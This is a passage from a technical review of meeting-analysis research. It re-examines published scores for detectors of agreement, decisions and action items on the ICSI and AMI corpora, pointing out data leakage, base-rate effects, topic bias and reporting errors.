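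They dealt with this imbalance by splitting the utterances of the majority class into portions, each as large as the minority class. They trained a separate model on each portion together with all the minority examples, and then averaged the models' estimates. This uses all the data while keeping every training set balanced. Compared with ordinary training, it raised recall for agreement from 44.0% to 50.5% and lowered precision from 81.8% to 79.2%. The final scores, from tests on shows left out of training, were:

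| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 79.2% | 50.5% | 0.62 |
| Disagreement | 69.2% | 46.9% | 0.56 |

The system missed about half of the agreements and about half of the disagreements, but most of those it flagged were correct. The definition of agreement probably helped. Wang and colleagues also counted cases in which a speaker accepts another speaker's statement or proposition, and questions made up nearly three-quarters of the utterances that opened such exchanges. A guest's "yes, that's correct" to an interviewer is easier to detect than a colleague's murmured "yeah" during a discussion, but the guest may only be confirming a fact.

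Adding prosody to all the other features raised F1 by almost 5 percentage points for disagreement but only 0.1 for agreement. This may be because the words of an agreement are usually clear enough on their own, while people often disagree in words that look neutral in a transcript. Tone of voice may still matter for some agreements, such as a reluctant "yeah", that are too rare in broadcasts to affect the score.

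Detection was harder in Arabic, where precision for agreement was 89.2% but recall was only 30.1%. When Wang and colleagues replaced hand-made annotations of speaker roles and turns of phrase with automatic ones, F1 for agreement fell by about one point in English but ten in Arabic. Both languages still had human transcripts, so even the automatic condition was easier than real use.

### An AMI detector in detail

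Germesin and Wilson's detector is the clearest example of how misleading a good accuracy figure can be. They randomly split 20 AMI meetings into 16 for training and 4 for testing. The training meetings contained 15,148 dialogue acts, of which 549 were agreements and 66 were disagreements.

The paper does not discuss a flaw in its split between training and test meetings. AMI meetings come in series, in which the same four people work on the same project, and all four test meetings belong to series that also supplied training meetings. The detector was therefore trained on the test speakers' habits, such as who says "yep" and who says "definitely". Its scores would probably be lower on new speakers.

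The detector has an optional first stage of seven hand-written rules, applied in order. Six exclude units. For example, a unit cannot be an agreement if everything substantial in the preceding 13 units came from the same speaker, if it follows more than 15 seconds of silence, or if it is longer than 15 words. The seventh rule matches phrases such as "I agree".

The rules discarded about a quarter of the agreements and disagreements in the test meetings. They ruled out 3,362 of the 3,920 test units and were wrong about 21 of them. That is an error rate of only 0.6%, but a baseline accuracy of 97.8% implies that the meetings contained only about 86 agreements and disagreements in all.

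One rule also relies on human annotations that partly reveal the correct label. It excludes units in which annotators marked no subjective content, and it removed 1,890 units without a mistake. Mistakes were very unlikely because agreement is one of the kinds of subjective content the annotators were marking.

For the second stage, Germesin and Wilson compared a decision tree with a conditional random field, a model that takes the surrounding labels into account when it labels a unit. Both could use the rules' output as a feature, so a unit that the rules had rejected was not necessarily lost. The top levels of the decision tree asked only about words and dialogue act labels, such as whether a unit began with "yeah". These labels came from human annotators too. The best versions of both models did without the rules:

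| System | Accuracy | Precision, agreement | Recall, agreement | F1, agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "neither" | 97.8% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional random field | 98.1% | 58.8% | 34.6% | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Decision tree | 97.8% | 48.5% | 42.4% | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The decision tree finds more agreements than any other version, but its accuracy is the same as that of a program that never detects anything. Of about 85 agreements in the test meetings, the conditional random field found about 29, with about 20 false alarms, and the decision tree found about 36, with about 38 false alarms. The tree's false alarms cancel out its extra correct answers in the accuracy figure, but a user who wants to check every possible agreement might still prefer it.

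Neither system found any disagreements in the test meetings, although both had done very well on those in the training data. They had apparently memorised the 66 examples without learning what disagreements have in common. The test was also weak, because the test meetings must have contained only a handful of disagreements.

When Germesin and Wilson examined the errors, they found that the system concentrated on one-word agreements such as "yeah". They suggest separate detectors for short and long agreements, and adding video, since a nod could help to distinguish a short agreement from a backchannel. (A nod can be ambiguous in the same way, because people also nod to show that they are listening.)

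### Finding whom the speaker agrees with

Detecting a "yeah" is of little use without identifying whom the speaker agrees with. If Tom says "Yeah, it really is" after Priya's remark about the short notice, a program that linked his words to Maya instead would record him as supporting Maya's plan. Germesin and Wilson believed their system was the first to look for this target speaker.

The simplest way to guess whom a speaker is agreeing or disagreeing with is to pick the last other person who spoke. This is right for 66% of agreements but only 45% of disagreements. The gap between the first word of the target utterance and the first word of the response averaged 3.5 seconds but ranged up to 47.7 seconds, so a fixed time limit would miss some targets.

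Germesin and Wilson's method looks back through the last ten units for one that forms an adjacency pair with the response, and chooses that unit's speaker. If it finds none, it chooses the last other speaker. The method chose the right person in 80.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.52, compared with 64.5% for the simple baseline. The gain is 15.8 percentage points, or about 24% of the baseline, and it removes about 44% of the baseline's errors. They report a 56% improvement, which matches neither percentage.

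Most of the method's correct answers came from easy cases, where the target was the last other speaker. It got 163 of these 164 cases right, compared with 40 of 78 when the target was the speaker before that and 1 of 12 when it was one speaker further back. The method relies more on adjacency pairs as the gap grows. Human annotators had marked these pairs, but a program would have to find them itself in a new recording.

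Errors in the two tasks also compound. If a system finds 34.6% of agreements and identifies the right speaker for 80.3% of those, it gets both right for about 28% of all agreements, assuming the two kinds of error are independent. It would still have to determine which of that speaker's remarks was the target, and whether the remark was a proposal.

### Why the ICSI and AMI scores are not comparable

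Read as a ranking, the published accuracies suggest steady progress from 2003 to 2009, with a great leap at the end:

| System | Meetings | Always choosing the commonest class | System's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillard and colleagues, words only | ICSI | about 62% | 82% |
| Galley and colleagues, all features | ICSI | about 62% | 86.9% |
| Hahn and colleagues, contrast classifier | ICSI | about 62% | 87.1% |
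| Hahn and Ostendorf, co-EM | ICSI | about 62% | 89.8% |
| Germesin and Wilson, conditional random field | AMI | 97.8% | 98.1% |

The AMI system's higher accuracy comes from the data. The system was only 0.3 points more accurate than always choosing the most common class, while the ICSI systems improved on that baseline by 20 to 28 points. The order reverses when the systems are compared by kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If Galley and colleagues' ICSI system used each class about as often as the annotators did, its accuracy of 86.9% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.74, well above the 0.39 on AMI.

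That comparison is misleading too, this time in favour of ICSI, because the ICSI accuracies merge agreements with backchannels, whereas on AMI a backchannel that the system flags as an agreement counts as an error. With the overall ICSI shares, a program that recognised every backchannel and every "other" spurt, but labelled all agreements and disagreements "other", would be right about 23% plus 62% of the spurts. Its accuracy of 85% would be better than Hillard and colleagues' 82% and close to everything published before 2008. The real systems did detect some agreements and disagreements, but their accuracies alone don't show how many.

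The AMI system has to make a harder distinction, because a lone "yeah" can be an agreement in AMI but always counts as a backchannel in ICSI. However, the AMI system also used hand-made dialogue act labels, including one for backchannels. A fair comparison would require running the methods on the same recordings with the same labels and reporting precision and recall for each class separately.

### Newer models and the sound of agreement

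Recent research has paid more attention to whether a model can use the recording when it contradicts the transcript. *When Text Misleads* (2026) poses multiple-choice questions about spoken dialogues and distinguishes the answer that the words alone support from the one that the words and audio support together. In its "conflict" cases, the two answers differ, and the one that uses the audio is correct. A model should also not change its answer when the audio and transcript agree.

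Scoring a system only on cases where tone and words conflict tests the value of prosody better than the averages that Wang and colleagues report. If Priya had said "Yeah, let's do that" with a long pause and a sigh, for example, a useful system would have to detect the conflict. Suppose that tone reverses the meaning of the words in one agreement out of fifty. A system that used tone perfectly could correct at most 2% of those labels, so its overall score would barely change. On the conflict cases alone, it would label every one correctly, while a system that read only the transcript would get them all wrong.

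Other work has moved further from the original task of labelling spoken agreement and disagreement. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) deals with hidden disagreement, where people understand the same matter differently, such as what a term means or how far a plan extends, but nobody says so.

Neither of these targets matches the agreements that annotators marked in the ICSI and AMI meetings, so success on them would not show how much current models improve on the older systems. Modern language models can use far more context than the few neighbouring units that Germesin and Wilson's system used, which should help them identify what a "yeah" responds to. To measure how much this helps, researchers could run a current model on the ICSI spurts and score agreements and backchannels separately, or test it on AMI groups absent from its training data, with the adjacency pairs and dialogue act labels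 removed.

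## Finding where decisions are made in meetings

People in meetings mostly agree with statements and opinions, so detecting agreement is not enough to find decisions. Researchers instead train detectors on decision labels and add other evidence, such as who is speaking and which agenda item the group has reached. They trained nearly all of these detectors on the same role-played AMI meetings, so the scores are little evidence of how well the detectors work in meetings on other subjects.

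### Two papers on the same fifty meetings

Hsueh and Moore published two papers in 2007 that used the same 50 meetings, the same labels and the same kind of classifier but reported very different scores. The classifier, a maximum entropy model, gives each feature of a dialogue act a weight and converts the weighted total into a probability that the act is decision-related. Hsueh and Moore trained it on 40 meetings and tested it on the other 10, then repeated this with different splits until every meeting had been tested.

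In *What Decisions Have You Made*, the classifier processed only acts that annotators had already selected for a summary. In *Automatic Decision Detection in Meeting Speech*, it searched complete transcripts, though Hsueh and Moore also ran it on the selected acts.

| Paper | Acts searched | Features | Match allowed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Decisions Have You Made* | Selected | All | Exact | 72% | 54% | 0.62 |
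| *What Decisions Have You Made* | Selected | All | Within 10 seconds | 76% | 64% | 0.70 |
| *Automatic Decision Detection* | Selected | All | Within 20 seconds | 37% | 38% | 0.36 |
| *Automatic Decision Detection* | Complete transcript | All | Within 20 seconds | 35% | 19% | 0.24 |
| *Automatic Decision Detection* | Complete transcript | Words only | Within 20 seconds | 22% | 39% | 0.28 |

The fall in F1 from 0.62 to 0.24 could be mostly due to the base rate, which drops from 12.7% of the selected acts to 1.5% of a complete transcript. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, this change alone would have lowered the detector's F1 to 0.30.

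The third row of the table makes this explanation doubtful. On selected acts, where decisions are just as common as before, the detector in the later paper scored only 0.36, even with a wider margin for error. About three-quarters of the gap between the lenient scores of 0.70 and 0.24 is therefore not due to the base rate, and Hsueh and Moore do not explain it. The 0.70 is close to what the later detector scored on its own training meetings (0.66 to 0.70), so the earlier scores may also have come from meetings the classifier had already seen, although the earlier paper presents them as test results. The earlier paper also contains at least one error, because it reports a lower score for the detector without topic features under the lenient rule than under exact matching, and a lenient rule cannot turn a correct flag into a wrong one.

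The later paper alone gives a safer estimate of the effect of rarity. Moving to complete transcripts lowered F1 from 0.36 to 0.24, with recall halving and precision hardly changing. When more than 98% of the acts in the training data are irrelevant, a classifier needs much stronger evidence before it flags anything, so rarity led to missed decisions instead of false alarms.

The results for topic segments were no better. The detector that used all features had an F1 of 0.44, and the one that used only words had 0.49. Flagging every segment would give 0.48.

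Later papers give different figures for this work. Fernández and colleagues cite an F1 of 0.35, and 0.33 for words alone, as the baseline. *Automatic Decision Detection* does report an F1 of 0.35, but for the selected acts, with automatically assigned dialogue act labels. Neither paper reports an F1 of 0.33 for words alone. Fernández and colleagues may have worked from an earlier draft or taken the figures from the wrong table. The scores to compare with those of detectors that search whole meetings are 0.24 and 0.28.

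### Which cues helped

Hsueh and Moore found that people say "we" more often than "I" or "you" when they make a decision. They also name what they are deciding about, with phrases such as "advanced chips", and use fewer negative expressions such as "I don't think" and "I don't know". The project manager produced 42.5% of the decision-related acts, compared with the 25% expected from an equal split among four people, but this may be because project managers talk more. Decisions were less frequent in kick-off meetings, and their frequency depended heavily on the agenda topic.

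Delivery also provides cues. Speakers tended to talk either very fast or very slowly at a decision point, and their pitch usually rose and then fell from the middle of the act. False starts and unfinished fragments were more common just before a decision-related act, while suggestions and requests for opinions were less common before and after it. *Summarizing Decisions in Spoken Meetings* (2016) adds two cues: whether an act belongs to a question-and-answer pair or receives positive feedback, and how far it is from phrases such as "wrap up" and "recap".

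Words were by far the most useful evidence. On the selected acts with exact matching, a classifier using only words had an F1 of 0.38, compared with 0.17 for topic features and 0.10 for prosody. Removing words from the full model lowered its F1 from 0.62 to 0.44. On complete transcripts, the same change lowered it from 0.24 to 0.11.

Contextual features such as the speaker's role and the type of meeting scored zero on their own, although the project manager's share shows that roles do differ. Suppose, hypothetically, that the project manager produced 35% of the selected acts. Knowing that the project manager is speaking would then raise the chance of a decision-related act from 12.7% to about 15%, so a classifier that flags only acts with a probability above 50% would still flag none. Weak cues become useful only in combination, and even then these features raised precision but lowered recall.

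One discussion in the AMI meetings suggests why a single classifier has difficulty. The group was considering whether the remote control needed a feature to help people find it when they lost it. Annotators marked four dialogue acts as decision-related. Speakers raised the question in one, argued in two others that the remote was distinctive and would be easy to see, and announced in the last that the group had decided not to worry about it for now. The four acts have little vocabulary in common, so a classifier that treats them as one class has few patterns to learn. Hsueh and Moore suspected that this had lowered their scores.

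### A separate classifier for each role

Fernández and colleagues addressed this by training one classifier for each role in their labelling scheme (issue, proposal, restatement and agreement) and a second-level classifier that looks for the roles occurring together. The detector works as follows:

1. Each of the four role classifiers labels every utterance and reports how confident it is. In the exchange about the training day, the proposal classifier should flag "Let's pay it and take the fourteenth", and the agreement classifier should flag "Yeah, let's do that".
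2. The second-level classifier takes these labels and confidence scores over a window of 25 utterances, the average length of a decision discussion in the data. It judges whether the window belongs to a decision sub-dialogue, the region in which a group discusses and adopts one decision.
3. The program withdraws any role label that falls outside the regions it has found. A lone "yeah" in a conversation about lunch should lose its agreement label at this point.

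All the classifiers are support vector machines. Fernández and colleagues trained them on 16 of their 17 meetings, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested on every meeting. To score the regions, they cut each meeting into 30-second windows and checked whether the program had classified each window correctly. Their baseline was a "flat" detector, which used one classifier for all decision-related utterances.

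| Detector, on manual transcripts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Hsueh and Moore's labels | 21% | 97% | 0.34 |
| Flat, role labels merged into one class | 34% | 96% | 0.50 |
| Structured, words only | 39% | 91% | 0.55 |
| Structured, best features | 43% | 88% | 0.58 |
| Structured, best features, no agreement class | 36% | 91% | 0.52 |

The structured detector finds decision regions much better than its role classifiers find individual utterances. Even after correction, and with a margin of 20 seconds, the classifiers had F1 scores of only 0.28 for issues, 0.38 for proposals, 0.16 for restatements and 0.39 for agreements. Several unreliable flags close together are better evidence of a decision than any one alone.

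Bui and Peters (2010), in *Decision detection using hierarchical graphical models*, report that decision discussions make up 23.9% of utterances in these 17 meetings. If the same share holds for time, about 14 of the 60 windows in a half-hour meeting are true. The flat detector would flag about 40 windows and the structured detector about 29, so a user would listen to 15 minutes of recording with the structured detector instead of 20 with the flat one. A program that flagged the entire meeting would have an F1 of 0.39. These estimates are probably low, because a window can count as true when a discussion covers only part of it.

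Removing the agreement class lowered the detector's precision by 7 points and its F1 by 6, and both drops were statistically significant. In the half-hour meeting, the user would have about 36 windows to check instead of 29. The second-level classifier significantly improved precision for issues and proposals only when the agreement class was included. The classifier for agreement itself worked best with the words of five utterances on either side, while one on either side was enough for the other roles, which is consistent with "yeah" being ambiguous.

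Automatic speech recognition, with about 27% of words wrong, lowered the structured method's F1 from 0.58 to 0.51. Fernández and colleagues report that this drop was not significant, but that the method's remaining lead over the flat detector, 0.51 against 0.50, was. This is possible if the small lead was consistent across meetings and the larger drop was not. But a one-point lead would make no difference to a user, so the benefit of the structured method is doubtful on uncorrected transcripts.

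### Detecting decisions during the meeting

A list of the decisions made so far could be useful during a meeting, particularly a long one. Frampton, Huang and colleagues (2009), in *Real-time decision detection in multi-party dialogue*, adapted the structured detector to work while the meeting is running. After every 15 new utterances, their program processes those 15 together with the previous 15, since a discussion may begin in one set and continue into the next. It merges overlapping regions from successive runs and discards duplicates.

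A run takes about four seconds, and people take about a minute to produce 15 utterances, so the program easily keeps up. It typically finds a decision within about a minute. Frampton and colleagues chose 15 by comparing settings on the same 17 meetings. Performance rose up to 15 utterances and then levelled off. Decision discussions also averaged 15 utterances in these transcripts, which contain fewer and longer utterances than the manual ones.

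The real-time detector had a precision of 40%, a recall of 82% and an F1 of 0.54. A flat real-time detector had an F1 of 0.44, and a structured detector that worked on better transcripts after the meeting had 0.55. The first detector scored only one point lower than the one used after the meeting, although the live recogniser gets roughly 35% of words wrong in general use, compared with 23% for the slower version. This is a more encouraging result for speech recognition than the one-point lead in the earlier study.

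The program was much worse at identifying what people were doing within a region. Even with a 20-second margin, only 9% of the utterances it labeled as proposals and 15% of those it labeled as agreements were correct. Someone could use it to find which part of the meeting to replay, but could not rely on it to quote the proposal.

### Modelling the course of a discussion

Detectors that depend on words suffer from speech recognition errors and may fail when the subject changes. In *Extracting decisions from multi-party dialogue using directed graphical models and semantic similarity*, Bui, Frampton and colleagues (2009) therefore left out the words and used each utterance's length, duration, position in the meeting, prosody, and hand-labelled dialogue act type.

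They used directed graphical models, the family to which Galley and colleagues' Bayesian network belongs. Such a model breaks the probability of a whole set of variables into smaller pieces:

- P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The parents of a variable are the variables that directly affect its probability. For example, an utterance's likely length can depend on whether it is a proposal, and the probability that it is a proposal can depend on whether the previous utterance was one. The model calculates the probability of each role from the observed features.

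Bui and colleagues then turned the roles into regions, each of which had to begin with an issue and contain at least one resolution. They reached an F1 of 0.55 on 30-second windows, compared with 0.50 for the support vector machines without word features, but the difference was not significant. Their rules did not require a region to contain agreement, yet the detector located decisions about as well as the earlier detectors.

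Bui and Peters replaced the rules with a third level in the model. The bottom level holds the observed features, the middle level holds the roles, and the top level holds a variable for whether the utterance is part of a decision discussion. The model links neighbouring utterances because discussions continue for some time.

A rough calculation shows how much it can help to know whether the previous utterance was part of a decision discussion. If these discussions average 25 utterances, an utterance inside one is followed by another from the same discussion about 96% of the time. Suppose that 24% of all utterances are inside decision discussions, and that a particular utterance has features twice as common outside them as inside. Judged alone, that utterance has about a 14% chance of being inside one. If the previous utterance was certainly inside, the chance rises to 92%. A model that uses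 the previous utterance can therefore keep a discussion together through a joke or a digression, where a detector that judged each utterance separately would split it.

The three-level model had a precision of 69%, a recall of 96% and an F1 of 0.80. On the same meetings, with the same division into training and test sets, the rule-based model scored an F1 of 0.55 and the support vector machines 0.50. By the estimate above, the three-level model would flag about 20 windows in a half-hour meeting, or ten minutes of recording. This would be a large practical improvement, but there are several reasons for caution.

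The model used manual transcripts and hand-labelled dialogue acts, which are cleaner inputs than a working product would have. The hand labels mattered little, since F1 was still 0.78 without them. That is a surprisingly high score for a model using only the length, duration and position of utterances. AMI's fixed agenda may make position in the meeting more informative than it would be elsewhere. Karan, Khare and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Topic Bias when Detecting Decisions in Dialogue*, also object that the model assumes a fixed structure for discussions instead of learning it from data.

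Bui and Peters also chose the probability threshold that gave the highest F1, and picked the best-performing of several hand-built model structures. They do not mention using separate meetings to make these choices. If they used the test results, the 0.80 is too high. Tuning is unlikely to explain the whole 25-point gap, because Bui and colleagues had tuned their thresholds by hand too. A test on new meetings with the threshold already fixed would show how much of the gain is real.

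### Locating a decision to within five minutes

Kim and Rudin (2013), in *Learning About Meetings*, took a simpler approach and used more of the AMI collection, 95 meetings in all. They divided the meetings into frames of about five minutes and counted six types of dialogue act in each: information, requests for information, offers, directives, acceptances and rejections. A classifier used these six counts to predict whether the group was making a decision in that frame. Frames without a decision outnumbered those with one by three to one.

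Their best classifiers reached an AUC of 0.87, where AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate. This means that they scored a randomly chosen decision frame above a randomly chosen non-decision frame 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It does not mean that they classified 87% of frames correctly.

Kim and Rudin also report F1 scores, but these depend heavily on each classifier's classification threshold. Two classifiers with the same AUC of 0.87 had F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.62. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. A third classifier has a reported AUC of 0.86, but its precision of 86% and recall of 95% would require an AUC of at least 0.90, given that one frame in four was a decision frame. The AUC values are probably a better guide than the F1 scores.

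The design makes the task easier than it may appear, because a half-hour meeting contains only six such frames and people assigned the act labels. A correct flag still leaves five minutes to search. Kim and Rudin do not state whether frames from one meeting could appear in both the training and the test data. If they could, a classifier could benefit from a particular group's habits.

In Kim and Rudin's linear classifier, acceptances counted against a decision, with a weight of −0.27. Rejections had a weight of −0.20, while information had +0.30 and requests for information +0.11. Kim and Rudin suggest that once a group has narrowed down its options, people want to check that they have all the relevant facts.

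This result seems to conflict with that of Fernández and colleagues, whose detector got worse without agreement, because the two studies measured different things. Fernández and colleagues trained their agreement classifier on assent to a decision and looked for it close to an issue and a proposal. Kim and Rudin counted acceptances of anything over five minutes. Kim and Rudin also took their decision labels from AMI's decision summaries, and annotators who work from summaries seldom mark assent. A burst of "yeah" right after a proposal can be a good sign of a decision even if frequent acceptances over five minutes are not.

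### Topic words and decision words

Every meeting in the AMI role-play is about a remote control, so a detector can find decisions by relying on words specific to that product. Frampton and colleagues found that the words that best predicted each role included "energy" and "color" for issues and "kinetic" and "green" for resolutions. These words help find decisions in a remote-control project, but they would be useless in a meeting about school admissions, where a passing mention of green energy could even cause a false detection.

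Karan and colleagues investigated this topic bias on the 17 meetings that Fernández and colleagues had labelled. They first listed the 50 most probable words for each role according to a simple classifier. Fourteen of the issue words were about the topic, compared with six of the resolution words and three of the agreement words. Agreement is less affected because people say "yeah" and "okay" whatever they are discussing.

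They then read the 656 utterances with a role label, drew up a list of 115 topic words, and deleted those words from the training transcripts. They tested two detectors with and without this masking. The simpler one was a logistic regression on word frequencies. The other used BERT, an early transformer language model, to turn each utterance into a list of numbers, and a second network to read these in sequence. The scores are for 30-second windows:

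| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 33.7% | 88.5% | 0.527 |
| Logistic regression, topic words removed | 35.5% | 90.6% | 0.510 |
| BERT | 41.9% | 76.1% | 0.540 |
| BERT, topic words removed | 42.7% | 77.0% | 0.547 |

At least one of the F1, precision and recall figures in the first row must be wrong. The listed precision and recall give an F1 of 0.49, and averaging over meetings could only lower it. BERT's advantage over the older method may therefore be about five points instead of one. Even so, BERT did no better than the support vector machines of 2008, which also used information about speakers and dialogue acts. Training BERT on only 17 meetings was so unstable that Karan and colleagues ran it 16 times for each test meeting and kept the most confident version.

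Surprisingly, masking useful words raised BERT's F1 from 0.23 to 0.26 for issues and from 0.29 to 0.33 for resolutions, though it lowered F1 by about one point for agreement. In one decision-related utterance that BERT had missed, masking shifted its attention from "chip" and "print" to "decision", and BERT then detected it. In another, which BERT had previously detected, masking removed the clue "backup", so BERT relied on "are we going to" and missed the utterance. Karan and colleagues blame the small dataset, which contains too few examples of each general phrase.

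Their experiment probably understates how much topic bias harms detection. The test meetings were all about a remote control too, so a detector that had memorised "kinetic" still benefited from it. A better test would be to train on AMI and then detect decisions in meetings about something else.

### Business meetings and newer language models

For *Meeting Decision Tracker* (2022), Inoue, Nguyen and colleagues recorded real meetings between Japanese companies and their clients in fields such as banking and insurance. Annotators labelled about 31,500 utterances as decisions or not, and about 6% were decisions. The annotators' kappa was 0.67, so one annotator scored against another would have an F1 of about 0.69.

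Inoue and colleagues' detector uses a Japanese version of BERT. It takes five utterances at a time and keeps only its prediction for the fourth, so each prediction is based on that utterance, the three before it and the one after. They included the later utterance because an affirmative reply makes a decision more likely. The detector had a precision of 48%, a recall of 55% and an F1 of 0.51 when it was trained to label all five utterances together, but its F1 was 0.42 when it was trained to label only the fourth. Adding training examples made by translating utterances into other languages and back did not help.

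An F1 of 0.51 on single utterances is good by the standards of this research, especially as Inoue and colleagues don't mention counting near misses as correct. Their definition of a decision may have made the task easier. To keep labels consistent, annotators shared a list of typical expressions, including "I decided to..." and "I have to...". A program can learn such phrases fairly easily, but "I have to" often introduces one person's task and may have nothing to do with a group's choice. If 6% of the 1,425 test utterances were decisions, the detector found about 47 of 85 and wrongly flagged about 51 other utterances.

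More recent work often asks language models what was decided instead of where in the conversation the decision was made. *Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data on dynamic group decision-making* (2026) applies this approach to group chats about where to eat. A model lists the participants, the restaurants they mention and the one they choose. It also rates how strongly each person makes suggestions and how agreeably they respond to other people's. *Finding Common Ground* (2025) compares how well six language models detect a participant's position on an issue and whether it is positive, negative or neutral. The participants in its decision conferences are also language models.

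A high score on either task would not show that a model can find decisions in a spoken meeting. A restaurant chat has one obvious question and a short list of possible answers, whereas a project meeting may settle several questions and leave others open. Simulated participants may also state their positions more clearly than people do. Running a current model on the 17 AMI meetings would allow a direct comparison with the older detectors, but those transcripts have been public for years and may be in its training data. Testing it on newly recorded meetings about a different subject would be better, and would also measure topic bias.

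### Comparing the detectors

The fairest comparison is among the studies that used 30-second windows on the same 17 meetings, although their inputs differ. Some detectors used hand-labelled dialogue acts, while Frampton and colleagues' used only the output of a live speech recogniser. Apart from Bui and Peters' 0.80, the main results lie between 0.51 and 0.58, and changing from support vector machines to BERT made little difference. The other rows use different labels or units, so a higher number in them does not mean a better detector.

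| Study | Data | Unit | Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsueh and Moore, selected acts | 50 AMI meetings, only acts chosen for a summary | Dialogue act | Exact match | F1 0.62 |
| Hsueh and Moore, complete transcripts | 50 AMI meetings | Dialogue act | Within 20 seconds | F1 0.24 (words only: 0.28) |
| Fernández and colleagues | 17 AMI meetings | Decision region | 30-second windows | F1 0.58 (speech recognition: 0.51) |
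| Frampton and colleagues | Same 17, live speech recognition | Decision region | 30-second windows | F1 0.54 |
| Bui and colleagues | Same 17, no word features | Decision region | 30-second windows | F1 0.55 |
| Bui and Peters | Same 17, no word features | Decision region | 30-second windows | F1 0.80 |
| Karan and colleagues, BERT | Same 17, words only | Decision region | 30-second windows | F1 0.54 (topic words removed: 0.55) |
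| Kim and Rudin | 95 AMI meetings, hand-labelled acts | Five-minute frame | Ranking of frames | AUC 0.87 |
| Inoue and colleagues | Japanese client meetings | Utterance | No margin mentioned | F1 0.51 |

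## Extracting what was decided and who will act

A detector that finds the right moment in a meeting may flag only "okay, let's do that", which is useless as a record. The content of the decision is in earlier turns, often from several speakers, so a program has to gather it and write a sentence that makes sense to someone who wasn't there. If the decision creates a task, the program also has to name the person responsible and any deadline.

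### From "let's do that" to a decision sentence

Suppose Maya, Tom and Priya go on to discuss lunch for their training day. Maya says they could bring sandwiches or have the hotel serve a hot lunch. "Hot lunch, but skip the afternoon cake," says Priya. "We'd need a vegetarian option," says Maya. Tom asks whether they could eat at one instead of twelve, and Priya replies that the trainer has to leave at three. "Okay, let's do that," says Maya. "I can tell the hotel," says Tom, and Priya adds, "They want to know by Thursday."

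A reasonable record would be: "The team will have the hotel's hot lunch at twelve, with a vegetarian option and no afternoon cake. Tom will tell the hotel by Thursday." None of these words come from "Okay, let's do that". Writing the record takes three choices:

1. What "that" refers to. The latest proposal is Tom's one o'clock lunch, but Priya has just given a reason against it, so Maya probably means the hot lunch. A program that always chose the latest proposal would record the wrong decision.
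2. Which amendments survive. Skipping the cake was part of Priya's proposal. Nobody accepted the vegetarian option aloud, but Maya asked for it and then said "let's do that", so it probably belongs in the record. The later lunch does not.
3. Who is bound. The choice of lunch commits all three, but only Tom has to contact the hotel. Nobody says his name, so the program must know whose voice said "I". The deadline comes from Priya.

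The record is also more definite than the conversation. Tom said "I can tell", but the record has "will tell", and twelve o'clock is inferred from his question. Both changes are sensible here, but similar changes can turn an idea into a commitment.

### Action items and their owners

*Detecting and Summarizing Action Items in Multi-Party Dialogue* (Purver, Dowding and colleagues, 2007) defines action items as public commitments to perform a given task. Action items are narrower than decisions, since a group can decide on a strategy, or to do nothing, without giving anyone a task.

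In one example from a meeting, A suggests that B could revise something by Tuesday, C supplies the word "proposal", A adds that B could send it around, and B says "OK sure sounds good". No single turn describes the whole task. People writing e-mail are more likely to put a task in one sentence, and earlier programs had reached an F1 of about 0.6 on e-mail sentences but only about 0.3 on meetings.

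Purver and colleagues used the two-level design that Fernández and colleagues later applied to decisions. At the first level, four classifiers detected a task's description, its timeframe, its owner, and agreement. The second level combined their results over ten utterances.

The data came from 18 ICSI meetings, in which only 1.4% of utterances had any of the four labels. Agreement between annotators (kappa) ranged from 0.64 to 0.78 for the separate labels, compared with 0.36 in an earlier study that used a single broad label. However, the annotators were three of the paper's authors, which probably raised agreement.

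Purver and colleagues compared this structured detector with a flat one. They scored each detector by 30-second windows and by overlap, where they counted a detected region as correct if it overlapped a true one by more than half.

| Detector | Scoring rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 30-second windows | 23% | 65% | 0.34 |
| Structured | 30-second windows | 31% | 51% | 0.39 |
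| Flat | Overlap | 24% | 64% | 0.35 |
| Structured | Overlap | 37% | 59% | 0.45 |

Based on the overlap scores, each detector would find about six of every ten action-item discussions. Along with those six, the flat detector would raise about 20 false alarms and the structured one about 10. The structured detector would save a user a good deal of checking, but most of its flags would still be wrong. With automatic speech recognition, its F1 fell to about 0.37 and its advantage over the flat detector was no longer statistically significant.

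The detector could recognise that someone had taken on a task, but it did not identify the person. Speakers usually assign tasks with phrases such as "I guess I'll" or "Could you maybe", so finding the owner requires working out who is speaking or being addressed. Purver and colleagues did not address this problem.

They tried to extract the task and the timeframe from utterances that people had already labelled. A parser produced short candidate phrases from the speech recogniser's output, and a ranking model selected the best one. For timeframes, this gave an F1 of 0.51, measured by overlap with the words annotators had marked, compared with 0.39 for keeping the whole utterance. For task descriptions, the F1 was 0.38, lower than the 0.43 for keeping the whole utterance. A deadline such as "by Tuesday" often fits in one phrase, but many utterances describing a task contributed only a single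 word to the description.

### Extracting, grouping and rewriting decisions

Fernández, Frampton and colleagues applied phrase extraction to decisions in *Identifying Relevant Phrases to Summarize Decisions in Spoken Meetings* (2008). From the 17 AMI meetings whose utterances they had labelled by role, they took only the 118 issue utterances and 179 resolution utterances, since agreements contain little information about what the group chose. Annotators then marked the words that belonged in a summary.

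Keeping the whole utterance was a strong baseline because about half of the words in issues and 59% of those in resolutions were relevant. Its F1 was 0.66 for issues and 0.74 for resolutions, and the best classifiers reached only 0.68 and 0.78. The parser-based method was more precise but missed so many relevant words that its F1 was below the baseline's. For resolutions, 78% of the words it selected were relevant, but it found only 58% of the relevant words.

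One of their examples shows a problem that better word selection would not fix. A speaker asks about sliders "for both volume and channel change", and another replies, "I was thinking kind of just for the volume". The annotators marked "just for the volume", which can't be understood without "sliders" from the earlier turn. They left out "I was thinking kind of" because the rules excluded words that express the speaker's attitude. Omitting these words does no harm when the group adopted the proposal, as it had in this hand-labelled data. But if a detector had flagged the utterance by mistake, they would have been the reader's best clue that it was only a suggestion.

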